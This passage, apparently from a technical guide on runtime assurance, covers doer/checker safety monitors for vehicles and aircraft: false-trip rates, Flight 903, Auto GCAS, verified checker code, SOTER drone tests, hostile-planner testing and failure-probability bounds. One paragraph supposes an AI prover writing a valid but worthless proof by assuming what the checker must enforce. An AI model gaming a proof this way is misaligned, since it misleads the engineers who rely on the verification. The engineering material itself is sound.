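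A vehicle with the fixed rule could hardly leave its depot. Taking speed into account halves the required gap, and the full stopping-distance formula shortens it by another 4.6 m with a few extra lines of code. Reading the planner's command shortens it by only 1.4 m more, and engineers must then also verify the motor controller, so many designers would leave that step out.

The same trade-off applies to more complicated machines. Hobbs and colleagues write that engineers can typically get an explicit formula for a safe set only by making the set conservative, and that for complex systems the resulting set may be far smaller than the largest possible safe set.

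### When nearly every trip is false

Suppose the delivery vehicle meets one real hazard in 10,000 hours, and its checker trips falsely once in 100 hours. Over 10,000 hours, the checker trips 101 times, and 100 of those trips are false. If $h$ is the rate of real hazards, $d$ the fraction the checker detects and $f$ the rate of false trips, the share of trips that are real is

$$\frac{hd}{hd + f} = \frac{0.0001}{0.0001 + 0.01} \approx 1\%$$

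This calculation assumes that the checker detects every hazard, so better detection can't raise the share of trips that are real. For half of the trips to be real, false trips would have to become 100 times rarer. Improving the planner lowers the share. If real hazards fell to one in 100,000 hours, the vehicle would be safer, but 99.9% of trips would be false.

A remote operator who supervises this vehicle for 2,000 hours a year sees 20 false trips a year and a real one every five years. The operator can reasonably expect the next trip to be false, and may be tempted to clear it without looking. Hobbs and colleagues report that people initially assume machines are perfect and lose trust quickly when they see errors. In a study of the F-16's ground-collision system, one pilot said a single needless recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

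Distrust of a checker can reduce safety more than a slight loss of sensitivity would, because people may switch off a checker they don't trust. A checker that detects 98% of hazards and stays on prevents nearly twice as many as one that detects 99.9% but is switched off half the time.

The acceptable rate of false trips also depends on what each one costs. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of lift doors, which should almost never close on a person but may reopen needlessly, since passengers can usually take the stairs. (They call a false alarm a type I error, as statisticians do. Littlewood and Rushby use type 1 for a missed hazard.)

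### American Airlines Flight 903

On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 flying from Boston to Miami, levelled off at 16,000 feet near West Palm Beach, Florida. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), both pilots said the autothrottle was set to hold 210 knots, but the flight recorder showed that it was not engaged. The aircraft slowed to about 170 knots and stalled. It rolled steeply left and right and fell more than 3,000 feet.

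During the upset, the main flight displays disappeared for two to three seconds. The pilots had only the standby instruments for attitude, airspeed and altitude. The first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest".

Computers called symbol generators produced the displays. To avoid showing the pilots false readings, these computers monitored their incoming data for implausibly fast changes, such as a roll of more than 40° per second. If they detected one, they reset and ran a self-test that took several seconds. On Flight 903, the aircraft was rolling that fast, so the data were correct.

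The monitor worked as specified, but the designers had chosen the wrong property to test. They wanted to detect bad data but tested for fast changes, which also occur in a real upset. Ordinary flights were unlikely to reveal the mistake, because airliners almost never roll that fast. Airbus told the NTSB that this was the first report of a reset during an upset. The average rate of false trips was therefore very low, but a false trip was most likely when the pilots most needed their displays. Having several displays didn't help, because the same motion could reset all of them.

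The NTSB (1997) accident record gives the probable cause as the crew's failure to maintain airspeed and then to use the proper recovery technique. The reset did not cause the stall. The pilots regained control, but one passenger was seriously injured. The upset also overloaded the vertical stabiliser and led to its replacement, according to FlightGlobal's *Investigation into 1997 American Airlines incident reveals flight control system allowed stabiliser*.

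The NTSB recommended changing the software so that an upset could not trigger a reset. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that designers could have built a much better monitor within that subsystem and conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution there. One of their alternatives is to add checksums, which are numbers calculated from the data before transmission. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a mismatch reveals corrupted data however fast the aircraft is moving. Checksums would not detect a faulty sensor, but comparing it with a second, independent sensor could. If two gyroscopes both measure a roll of 45° per second, the roll is probably real.

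### The F-16's ground-collision system

Auto GCAS, the system that saved the unconscious student pilot over Arizona, has to distinguish danger from normal flying in an aircraft that often flies fast and low on purpose. Its predecessor only gave warnings, and a former F-16 pilot writing for Fighter Sweep recalls nuisance alarms and false commands to pull up.

Auto GCAS uses a form of online simulation to test whether its own recovery manoeuvre would still work. Height above the ground would be a poor substitute for this test. This description combines Hobbs and colleagues' account with Hook and Skoog's slides, *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*.

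1. The system measures the aircraft's position and motion.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5g, five times the force of gravity.
3. It scans a stored terrain map, simplifies the terrain near that path into a profile, and adds buffers for uncertainty.
4. If the predicted path meets the buffered profile, the system takes control and flies the manoeuvre.
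5. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

The requirements have an unexpected order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. To avoid doing harm, the system must not act during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. To avoid interfering, it must not act during landings. For very low flying, pilots can also choose a "min" mode with smaller buffers and less protection. Hobbs and colleagues write that this order of priority was critical to getting pilots to accept the system.

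The order makes sense because the doer is a trained pilot who can nearly always fly safely. It would not suit the delivery vehicle, whose planner nobody has verified. If an F-16's terrain data fail, Auto GCAS can leave the pilot to fly, but the delivery vehicle's checker has to stop the vehicle when the distance sensor fails.

The developers defined a nuisance by the time available, which is how much longer the system could wait before starting the recovery. If the recovery started with zero time available, the aircraft would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery at the limit of their comfort. They then rated its timing and aggressiveness, and their own anxiety. From the results, the developers set a limit of 1.5 s. An automatic recovery that starts with less time available counts as nuisance-free,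 because an alert pilot would already have acted.

The buffers therefore have to fit into 1.5 s. The aircraft over Arizona was falling at more than 900 feet per second, and at that rate 1.5 s is about 1,350 feet. Large errors in the terrain map or the predicted manoeuvre would use up much of that height, so the requirements specify terrain data accurate enough for both safety and nuisance avoidance.

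The delivery vehicle's designers could run a similar study. A driver who brakes gently, at 2 m/s², needs 25 m to stop from 10 m/s. A checker that waits until 18.7 m will usually act only after a careful driver would have started braking.

In the latest count, dated 2 December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, and that Israel would install it on its own F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025) reports that three F-22s have also been saved. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy is about to install the system on two more types of aircraft.

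These counts are good evidence that the system prevents crashes, but they don't include needless recoveries. Saves are rare, so needless recoveries have to be rare too, or they will outnumber the saves. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* mentions more than 600 equipped F-16s in the US Air Force. If 600 aircraft had each flown 200 hours a year for 12 years, 12 saves would be one per 120,000 hours. Even one needless recovery per 10,000 hours would mean 12 for every save.

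### Four remedies

The best remedy is usually to check a better property, because this removes the cause of the false trips. It can mean replacing a crude rule, as in the table of gaps, or measuring something closer to the real hazard, as with the A340's fuel distribution.

It can also mean requiring more evidence before a trip. Suppose most of the delivery vehicle's false obstacles are stray reflections that vanish by the next scan. The checker could wait until an obstacle appears in two scans in a row. This adds 0.1 s to its reaction time, so the required gap at 10 m/s has to grow from 18.7 m to 20.4 m to keep the check as strong. A one-second wait, like the one in the Tempe vehicle's software, would require a gap of 36.4 m.

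The change adds only a counter to the code, but the designers must now show in the safety argument that the sensor detects real obstacles in consecutive scans. Otherwise, an obstacle detected only in every other scan would never cause a trip.

Other improvements need more inputs or a separate monitor for each hazard. Hook and Skoog prefer several simple monitors to one "mother of all" monitor, because simple ones are more robust and easier to verify. But two monitors may select different manoeuvres at once, so their design also needs rules for choosing between them, based on the consequences of each violation.

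A graded response makes any remaining false trips less disruptive. On the US Marine Corps' F/A-18s, a new system warns the pilot first and takes control only if the pilot doesn't respond, according to The Defense Post's *USMC Approves Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning for F/A-18 Hornets*. A driverless vehicle has nobody on board to warn, but its checker can cut the motor before applying the brakes.

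The 18.7 m gap allows for a planner that accelerates until the brakes act. If the checker has already cut the motor, the planner can't do that, and hard braking can wait until 16.5 m. With the same 0.4 s delay, the checker would have to cut the motor at 23.1 m to be sure it is off in time. The motor would cut out more often than the brakes used to come on, but a false trip at that stage would barely affect the driver behind. This design requires a second threshold in the checker and makes the motor cut-off safety-critical.

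A stronger fallback lets the checker intervene later. With brakes that reliably achieve 6 m/s², the delivery vehicle needs only 13.9 m instead of 18.7 m. Only one number in the checker's code changes, but the engineers have to prove that the brakes always achieve the new rate. Each remaining false trip is also harsher, because the driver 10 m behind would now hit the vehicle at 7.7 m/s instead of 3 m/s.

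Extra manoeuvres can also make a fallback stronger. The F-16's ground-collision system has one manoeuvre, but Hobbs and colleagues describe a related system for avoiding other aircraft that considers nine. Versions for small drones and cargo aircraft consider three or more. A common rule is to wait until only one manoeuvre would still work, and then use it. For example, a cargo aircraft in a valley may be unable to climb over the ridge ahead but still have room to turn left. Each added manoeuvre is another that the checker must predict in every cycle and that engineers must verify. People also find a single familiar manoeuvre easier to understand and trust.

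The last remedy is to give the doer the checker's limits so that it can plan within them. Suppose the planner brakes at a steady 2 m/s² to stop 0.5 m behind a parked van. The checker has to allow for sudden acceleration, so it trips when the vehicle is 5.2 m from the van and has slowed to 4.3 m/s. If the planner plans to stop 1 m behind the van instead, the checker never trips.

The designers can give the planner these limits in advance. The checker can also report each rejection, as in *Synergistic Simplex*, so that the planner can look for another route. Hook and Skoog's design includes an in-flight replanner beside the safety monitors for a similar purpose. Reporting rejections adds very little to the checker, which only sends a message and doesn't depend on a reply. This remedy comes last because it doesn't make the checker more permissive, and the vehicle may still have to take a detour.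 It also doesn't help with trips caused by bad sensor data. But it is simple enough to combine with any of the other remedies.

Letting the doer overrule the checker is the command-override anti-pattern, even though it would eliminate false trips more easily than any of these methods. In the example with 101 trips, the planner had calculated each time that its command was safe, so it would overrule the real trip along with the 100 false ones.

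### What to log and when to act

Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring how long the fallback is in control, how much it changes the doer's command, and how close the machine is to the safety boundary when the checker intervenes. For the delivery vehicle, a useful log would contain:

- for each trip, the condition that failed, the speed and gap, both controllers' commands, and the raw sensor data from several seconds before and after
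- the software and settings versions, the location and the weather
- the smallest margin in each hour of driving, including hours without a trip
- the braking rate and stopping distance in every hard stop
- every override, and all the time the checker spent switched off

The checker should send these data over a one-way link to a separate recorder, so that a full disk or a crashed logging program can't delay a verdict.

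Engineers then have to decide which trips were false. They can't observe what would have happened without the intervention, so they have to simulate it from the log, using the braking rate the vehicle achieved instead of the worst case. A trip was false if the fallback could safely have waited and the planner would have avoided the hazard in time. Some trips will remain unclear, and it is prudent to count these as real when judging the planner and as false when judging the checker.

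| Trend | Likely cause | Action |
|---|---|---|
| False trips cluster in one place or one kind of weather | The sensor or the property works badly there | Improve it, and avoid those conditions until then |
| Real trips increase after a planner update | The new planner is worse | Withdraw the update, even if nobody was hurt |
| Margins shrink without more trips | The planner is driving closer to its limits | Investigate before the next update |
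| Overrides or switched-off time increase | Operators no longer trust the checker | Review recent false trips with them |
| Trips stop altogether | The planner has improved, or the checker has failed | Test the checker with a planted obstacle |

Small changes in the number of trips may be due to chance. At one false trip per 100 hours, engineers should expect about ten in 1,000 hours. Fifteen or more would occur by chance about 8% of the time, but 20 or more would occur less than 0.5% of the time. A count of 20 would therefore justify an investigation.

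Real hazards are too rare for this kind of count. If one occurs every 10,000 hours on average, there is a 90% chance of seeing none in 1,000 hours, however good the checker is. The stopping distances are more informative because every hard stop, including one after a false trip, tests the fallback. If the vehicle even once needs more room than the checker allowed for, an assumption behind the envelope is wrong. The operator should then lower the speed limit for the whole fleet until engineers find out why.

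## Verifying and testing the checker

Engineers can discover a wrong assumption behind the checker from driving logs, but only after the vehicle has relied on that assumption, so they should find most errors before then. Splitting the claim that the checker keeps the vehicle safe into six smaller claims helps, because the smaller claims need different kinds of evidence.

| What has to be shown | For the delivery vehicle | Evidence |
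|---|---|---|
| The property implies safety | A vehicle with enough room to stop won't hit a stationary obstacle | Proof, for an idealised vehicle |
| The algorithm implements the property | The formula accepts only gaps that are long enough | Proof |
| The code implements the algorithm | Rounding, overflow and compilation never turn a rejection into an approval | Proof, or exhaustive tests if the code is small |
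| The timing holds | A verdict arrives every 0.1 s, and the brakes act 0.3 s after a command | Run-time analysis and measurement |
| The switch and the fallback work | Every rejection leads to braking | Proof for the logic, tests for the hardware |
| The model matches the machine | The brakes always achieve 4 m/s² | Tests and monitoring only |

Engineers can prove claims about a formula, a program or an idealised vehicle because they can write these down exactly, but they cannot prove claims about the condition of a physical part, such as whether a worn brake pad still grips.

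Attempting a proof also tends to expose missing assumptions. In *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer (2019) considers the seemingly obvious claim that a bouncing ball never rises above its starting height. This is false as stated because the ball might start with an upward velocity. The corrected version adds that the ball starts at rest, that gravity pulls it down and that a bounce doesn't speed it up. Fulton and Platzer's proof for a car similarly assumes that the car has room to brake at the start, so the delivery vehicle's checker should confirm this before the vehicle first moves.

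### Proving a hand-written check

Engineers can write the checker themselves and then prove that it meets its specification. The delivery vehicle's distance rule needs only a few lines of C, here with distances in millimetres and speeds in millimetres per second:

```
bool safe(int gap, int v) {
    int u = v + 800;                         // speed after 0.4 s
    int need = 2*v/5 + 160 + u*u/8000;       // stopping distance
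    return gap >= need;
}
```

At 10 m/s, `need` is 18,740 mm, which is the 18.7 m from earlier sections. The specification requires the gap to be at least the exact stopping distance whenever the function returns true. A program verifier takes the code and this specification and looks for any input that violates the specification.

It would find two problems. The first is a harmless rounding error. Integer division rounds down, so at 10.001 m/s the function accepts a gap of 18,742 mm although the vehicle needs 18,743.1 mm. Adding 2 mm to `need` fixes this. The second is a dangerous overflow. A 32-bit integer can't exceed about 2.1 billion, and `u*u` passes that limit at speeds above 45.5 m/s. If a faulty wheel sensor reports 50 m/s, the square typically wraps round to a negative number, so the required gap comes out at −194 m and the checker approves everything.

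Road tests at up to 12 m/s would never trigger this fault. Rejecting any speed outside the range from 0 to 12 m/s fixes it and leaves only 12,001 possible values of `v`. A test program could compare `need` with the exact answer for all of them in well under a second, and this exhaustive test would be as good as a proof.

### Generating the monitor from a specification

Instead of writing the code by hand, engineers can write the rule in a formal language and let a compiler produce the code. Copilot and RTLola are stream-based languages for this purpose. A stream is a sequence of values over time, such as the readings from one sensor, and each line of the specification defines a new stream in terms of others. In slightly simplified RTLola, the distance rule becomes:

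```
input gap   : Float64     // metres, from the checker's own lidar
input speed : Float64     // metres per second, from the wheel sensor

constant A := 2.0         // strongest acceleration by the planner
constant B := 4.0         // weakest braking
constant T := 0.4         // 0.1 s to the next check + 0.3 s brake delay

output v_end  := speed + A*T
output needed := speed*T + A*T*T/2.0 + v_end*v_end/(2.0*B)
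output ok     := gap >= needed
trigger not ok "Too close: brake"

output fresh @0.1s := ok.aggregate(over: 0.1s, using: count) >= 1
trigger not fresh "No current measurement: brake"
```

The `ok` stream gets a new value whenever both sensors report. The `fresh` stream counts those values every 0.1 s, so the vehicle also brakes if a sensor stops reporting. A longer window would tolerate late readings, but the designers would have to add the extra delay to `T`.

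Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues apply this approach to an air taxi in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*. The team came from the German Aerospace Center, the CISPA research centre and the air-taxi company Volocopter. Their doer uses ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their positions, to warn of other aircraft and propose ways to avoid them. ADS-B is precise, but an attacker can fake the broadcasts, so the industry standard requires a second sensor to confirm a position before the aircraft manoeuvres automatically. The monitor makes this comparison and filters the doer's advice. For example, it might allow only horizontal manoeuvres if the other aircraft doesn't report its altitude. The design has no separate fallback because a pilot flying by sight can manage without the advice.

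Before generating code, the RTLola compiler checks that no stream depends on its own current value, works out the order of evaluation and calculates how much memory each stream needs. It then produces Rust code with comments that link each function to its line in the specification. Torens and colleagues go through 16 objectives of DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, and argue that the formal language and the compiler help to meet most of them, though they don't claim formal credit for this. Reviewers would still read and test the generated code unless the developers qualified the compiler as a trusted tool, which is a separate and demanding process. The paper analyzes certification and reports no flights.

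It also contains errors that show why people still have to review the specification. One requirement says that for aircraft more than 14 nautical miles away, the error in bearing must not exceed 0.8°. The printed specification reverses this and raises the alarm when the error is at most 0.8°. It also calculates the "error" from the two aircraft's positions, using the formula used to set the limits, and never reads a bearing from the second sensor. The printed excerpt of the generated code omits the formula's brackets, so at 14 nautical miles it would give −1.55 radians instead of 0.014.

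These may be mistakes in preparing the figures rather than faults in working software, but they call for different safeguards. A proof that the code matches the specification would catch the missing brackets but not the reversed alarm, because code that matches the specification would also reverse the alarm. Two simple tests, one with a good bearing and one with a bad one, would reveal the reversal.

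### Deriving the checks from a proof about the physics

A generated monitor is only as good as the rule someone wrote. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive the rule from a safety proof instead. Engineers first describe the controller and the physics together and prove a statement of the form

$$\phi \to [(\text{ctrl};\ \text{plant})^*]\,\psi$$

Here $\phi$ is the starting condition and $\psi$ is the safety property. The controller (ctrl) chooses an action, the physical system (plant) responds, and the star means this repeats any number of times. The formula means that if $\phi$ holds at the start, $\psi$ holds after every possible run.

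Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. The controller runs at least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds and may choose any flow $f$ (negative when draining) that satisfies

$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m - x}{\varepsilon}$$

where $x$ is the current level and $m$ is the maximum. If the tank holds 100 litres, contains 99.5 and has a controller that runs every second, the inflow can be at most 0.5 litres per second. The proof covers every controller that obeys this limit, so the real one can be a neural network.

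ModelPlex then asks whether the model has any run that leads from the state before a step to the state after it. A theorem prover reduces this question to arithmetic that a small program can evaluate, and proves that the reduction is correct. The result is two checks:

- The **controller check** tests whether the model permits the doer's command. For the delivery vehicle, this is the familiar distance rule, and a command that fails it triggers the fallback.
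- The **plant check** tests whether the world has behaved as the model predicts. At 10 m/s with an acceleration of at most 2 m/s², the gap to a stationary obstacle can shrink by at most 1.01 m in 0.1 s. If it shrinks by 1.5 m, the obstacle is probably moving towards the vehicle, and the proof no longer applies.

The hand-written and RTLola versions of the distance rule have no plant check, so they would keep applying a formula for stationary obstacles even when the obstacle is an oncoming cyclist.

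A failed plant check, though, gives a warning without a guaranteed remedy. Mitsch and Platzer can prove the fallback safe only if there is a limit to how far reality departs from the model. The warning may also come too late. The plant check can't detect weak brakes on the delivery vehicle until the vehicle brakes hard, perhaps with a van 18.7 m ahead. A short, hard brake test at low speed before each trip would reveal the problem sooner.

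Sensor noise complicates both checks because readings never match a model exactly. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors measure only part of the state.

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extends the proof to machine code. Its small wheeled robot may drive at up to speed $V$ only if the obstacle is at least $\varepsilon V$ away, where $\varepsilon$ is the time between decisions. At 25 cm/s and 0.22 s, that distance is 5.5 cm. The software represents each number as an interval certain to contain the true value, so a comparison can be true, false or unknown, and the robot treats unknown as false. A compiler with its own correctness proof then translates the program for the processor.

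In one test, the team gave the robot a faulty controller that jumped to full speed near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it. The plant check also detected large sensor errors and obstacles that moved towards the robot in simulation.

Even this chain has trusted parts. Bohrer and colleagues list the cores of two theorem provers (about 12,000 lines), a hand-written parser, the program that solves the arithmetic, and the barrier that keeps the untrusted controller out of the checker's memory. The proof also assumes that the sensor readings are correct, and it does not rule out the program running out of memory and stopping. On the delivery vehicle, the switch would have to brake if that happened.

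### SOTER's drones

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) found in *SOTER* that timing assumptions are hard to guarantee. SOTER is a programming framework for robots in which each untrusted component has its own fallback and decision module. The decision module runs every $\Delta$ seconds and switches to the fallback if any possible sequence of commands could take the robot out of its safe set within $2\Delta$. The second $\Delta$ leaves time for the fallback to run at least once.

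The safety proof doesn't depend on how the doer works. The engineers need to know only which commands it can issue, and then show that:

1. the doer, the fallback and the decision module each run at least once every $\Delta$
2. the fallback, started anywhere in the safe set, stays inside it
3. the doer gets control back only in a smaller set, from which no commands could leave the safe set within $2\Delta$.

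They also show that the fallback eventually reaches this smaller set. Safety doesn't require that, but without it the doer might never regain control.

The team built a surveillance drone this way, with separate modules for planning a route, following it and landing before the battery runs out. They put bugs into the route planner so that some routes led through obstacles. On a short test course, the drone took 10 s with only the untrusted flight controller, which could crash it, 24 s with only the fallback, and 14 s with both.

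A longer test simulated 104 hours of flight over about 1,500 km. The doers were in control more than 96% of the time. A fallback took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times. In all 34 crashes, the decision module correctly switched to the fallback, but the operating system did not run it in time.

Roughly a quarter of the interventions failed, or nearly a third if the 109 include the crashes. The drone crashed about once every three hours despite a valid proof, because the first of the three conditions was false on that computer. Desai and colleagues think a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent these crashes, but they left that for future work. Conditions in the simulation were otherwise easy, with no wind, no moving obstacles and trusted position data.

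### Taxiing aircraft

A runway is a harder test because the checker also has to estimate the aircraft's position. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an aircraft that taxis using a neural network, which estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centre line. Three conventional monitors make the same estimate from GPS, from the painted line in the image and from the aircraft's measured accelerations. A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence, and another component commands the aircraft to travel at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft stops on the runway less often.

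The team at Collins Aerospace generated the selector and the speed logic from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness. To test the whole system, they deliberately trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and had it taxi at 4 pm, and trained another only on afternoon images and had it taxi at noon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. A badly trained network is a realistic doer because its errors look plausible. However, Cofer doesn't report the number of runs, and *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) calls the work a demonstration. It shows that the parts can work together but provides little evidence of how often they would fail.

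A team from NASA and Boeing built another monitor for such a network. He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, write its rules in temporal logic, which describes how conditions may change over time. One rule should raise an alarm if a large heading error lasts too long:

$$\Box\big((|he| > 10^\circ)\ \mathcal{U}_{[0,\,9\,\text{s}]}\ (|he| \le 8^\circ)\big)$$

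Here $he$ is the heading error, $\Box$ means "at all times" and $\mathcal{U}$ means "until". Read literally, the rule requires the error to stay above 10° until it is 8° or less. An aircraft that is recovering normally passes through 9°, where neither condition holds, and the alarm goes off. The intended rule is probably

$$\Box\big(|he| > 10^\circ \to \Diamond_{[0,\,9\,\text{s}]}\ |he| \le 8^\circ\big)$$

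which means that an error above 10° must fall to 8° within 9 s. Like the reversed alarm in the air-taxi specification, this mistake is easy to miss on the page and easy to find by running the rule on a few seconds of recorded data.

He and colleagues used simulated runs to study the limit on distance from the centre line. With a limit of 30 feet, almost every run broke it. At 40 feet about half succeeded, and at 50 feet all did. Runs that started to the left of the line did better than those that started to the right, which might point to a gap in the training data or a badly placed camera. Such experiments help predict when the checker will trip, but the limit should come from the width of the runway, because choosing the distance at which the network succeeds would fit the checker to the doer.

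For aircraft in flight, engineers also have to verify that a fallback is available when the checker activates it. Ancel (2024) describes a design for a NASA flight campaign in which onboard systems monitor the risk of losing control, the autopilot, nearby structures and departures from the expected flight. A separate function tracks which autopilot modes are available, ranks possible responses and triggers one, automatically or through the pilot. Tests of such a system should disable each mode in turn, since a plan to return home will not work if the aircraft has lost navigation.

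### Whether cheaper proofs allow a more complex checker

Writing formal proofs has been slow, specialised work. For VeriPhy, Bohrer and colleagues added about 7,000 lines of proof to an existing 15,000 just to confirm that their logic was sound. AI models can now write machine-checked proofs, so verification should take much less work.

Engineers don't have to trust an AI that writes proofs if a small program checks each step, which is itself a doer/checker arrangement. VeriPhy's proof checker handles proofs of around 200,000 steps and rechecked the robot example in 6.5 s. The research agenda by Zheng and colleagues also relies on independent checks of AI output, but it has no results yet on how much effort this would save.

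If an AI can prove that 5,000 lines of checker code match a one-page specification, keeping the code short matters less. The checker could then use a more exact stopping model or consider several escape manoeuvres, and would reject fewer safe commands.

The specification still has to be short enough for people to judge. An AI trying to complete a proof might assume that the gap is always above 20 m when the planner accelerates. The proof would be valid but nearly worthless, because it assumes what the checker is supposed to enforce. Someone has to compare every assumption with the real vehicle. A longer program also takes longer to run, and obstacle recognition mostly has no specification to prove anything against. Making proofs easier to produce therefore helps most with the second and third claims in the opening table, and hardly at all with the last.

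### Replacing the doer with a hostile one

To test the checker, engineers should replace the real planner with programs that behave badly in known ways, because tests with the real planner mostly show that the planner is good.

| Replacement planner | What it does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Sends a new random command every cycle | Unusual combinations and values |
| Stuck | Repeats its last command forever | Whether the checker judges the command, not the planner's health |
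| Delayed | Sends good commands 0.5 s late | Whether the switch rejects old commands |
| Malformed | Sends impossible numbers, or floods the link | Input handling and timing under load |
| Worst-case | Accelerates fully just after each check | The stopping distance itself |

Random commands are a weaker test than the worst-case planner, which drives the vehicle to the edge of the envelope at speed in every run. Random commands seldom do. If accelerations are drawn uniformly from −4 to 2 m/s², for example, the vehicle decelerates at 1 m/s² on average and tends to stop after about 50 m. Engineers can also start runs just inside the edge of the envelope, at different speeds and with different loads, first in simulation and then with a foam barrier.

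Tests with the worst-case planner should also include faults in shared resources. If engineers crash the checker while an ordinary planner is driving down an empty road, nothing happens and the test appears to pass. When they crash it while the worst-case planner is accelerating towards the barrier, the vehicle stops only if the switch defaults to braking. The same applies to a slowed clock, an overloaded processor, a power cut or a dirty sensor. He et al., for example, use a camera partly blocked by dirt or an insect as their failure case.

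In each run, the engineers should record when the bad command left the planner, when the checker rejected it, when the brakes received the fallback's command and when the vehicle reached its full braking rate. The first two give the detection time, and the other two show where any further delay arises. The delivery vehicle's total budget is 0.4 s.

The longest time matters more than the average. If 999 runs take 0.35 s and one takes 0.6 s, the average is still about 0.35 s, but at 10 m/s the slow run needs 22.0 m and the checker has allowed only 18.7 m. SOTER's crashes happened this way, so the timing tests should run with the processor under the heaviest load it could face.

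The test suite also needs testing. Engineers can plant errors in a copy of the checker, such as a reversed comparison, a missing range check or a braking rate of 8 m/s², and run the whole suite on it. If every test still passes, the suite has a gap.

### What to repeat after a change

The architecture is most useful when the doer changes. SOTER's proof treats the doer as a black box, so a new planner needs no new proof as long as it sends the same kinds of command within the same limits. ASTM F3269 is intended to allow this kind of upgrade. Engineers should still rerun the interface tests and watch for a change in how often the checker trips.

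Other changes reach further.

| Change | What remains valid | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New planner, same command limits | All proofs and the checker's code | Interface tests, trip monitoring |
| Stronger motor, 3 m/s² instead of 2 | The proof, which holds for any acceleration | The setting (the gap at 10 m/s becomes 19.9 m), motor and boundary tests |
| New rule in the checker | The vehicle model and brake data | The safety proof, code verification, timing and all hostile-doer tests |
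| New compiler or processor | The safety proof and the specification | Code verification and timing |
| New brakes, tyres or maximum load | The checker's code, if the formula is the same | Braking tests in the worst permitted conditions, tipping limit |
| New lidar | The braking data | Detection range, data timing, fault tests |
| Hillier routes | The code and timing | The allowance for slopes, brake tests on the steepest hill |

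Writing the proof with symbols instead of numbers saves a lot of this work. Fulton and Platzer's proof covers any acceleration and braking rates that satisfy its conditions, so a new motor requires evidence for one new number instead of a new proof.

The tools are also part of the system. Torens and colleagues recommend freezing the version of the RTLola compiler when development starts and archiving its source code, documentation and executable. Otherwise, recompiling after a one-line correction three years later could introduce hundreds of unintended differences in the generated code.

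Zheng and colleagues suggest treating specifications as versioned documents that change along with the learned model, its training data, the places where it operates and the evidence from its use. For the delivery vehicle, this could be a list of every assumption, each with the test that supports it and the parts it depends on. When a mechanic fits a different brand of tyre, the list would show that no valid test now supports the 4 m/s² braking rate, and the fleet operator could limit the vehicle's speed until someone repeats the test.

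## Estimating the remaining risk and making the case to a certifier

Proofs and tests always leave some doubt about the checker, and a certifier will ask how much risk that doubt represents. The product bound gives a first estimate, but it leaves out faults that make the doer and the checker fail at once. In a well-built system, these faults often make up most of the remaining risk.

### Adding shared faults to the bound

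Let $C$ be the probability that the doer and the checker share a fault, such as a misunderstood requirement. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that such a fault makes the system fail on every demand. The bound becomes

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + (1 - C) \times P_A \times P_B$$

where $P_A$ is the probability that the doer fails on a demand and $P_B$ is the probability that the checker is imperfect. They suggest $10^{-5}$ for $C$, $10^{-3}$ for $P_A$ and $10^{-2}$ for $P_B$ as plausible, cautious values. The product is $10^{-5}$, so the total is about $2 \times 10^{-5}$, or one failure in 50,000 demands.

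The three numbers need different kinds of evidence. Testing can support $P_A$ if the tests have the same mix of situations as real operation and someone can reliably judge each result. About 3,000 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that $P_A$ is below $10^{-3}$. Showing that it is below $10^{-4}$ with the same confidence takes about 30,000, which is near the practical limit according to Littlewood and Rushby.

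$P_B$ is a degree of belief, based on proofs, reviews and tests. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-4}$ credible, but acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. One failure in the final tests disproves the claim that the checker is perfect, and the team then has to replace it.

$C$ is the hardest to support. For two channels that share very little, Littlewood and Rushby think $10^{-7}$ could be plausible. They use $10^{-5}$ because British assessors commonly apply a "claim limit" and won't credit a system with a failure probability below about $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$, however good the evidence. The larger value also allows for a subtler link between the channels. An assessor who sees the doer fail in testing may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and then trust the checker less too.

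With $C$ at $10^{-5}$, improving the components soon stops reducing the total much. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ were both $10^{-4}$, their product would be $10^{-8}$, but the total would still be about $10^{-5}$. Some projects claim far smaller numbers. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) cites a claim of $10^{-9}$ for the combined safety systems of a British reactor design. Anyone who makes such a claim has to argue that shared faults are rarer than one in a billion, which work on the separate channels cannot establish.

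### When assessors are unsure of the numbers

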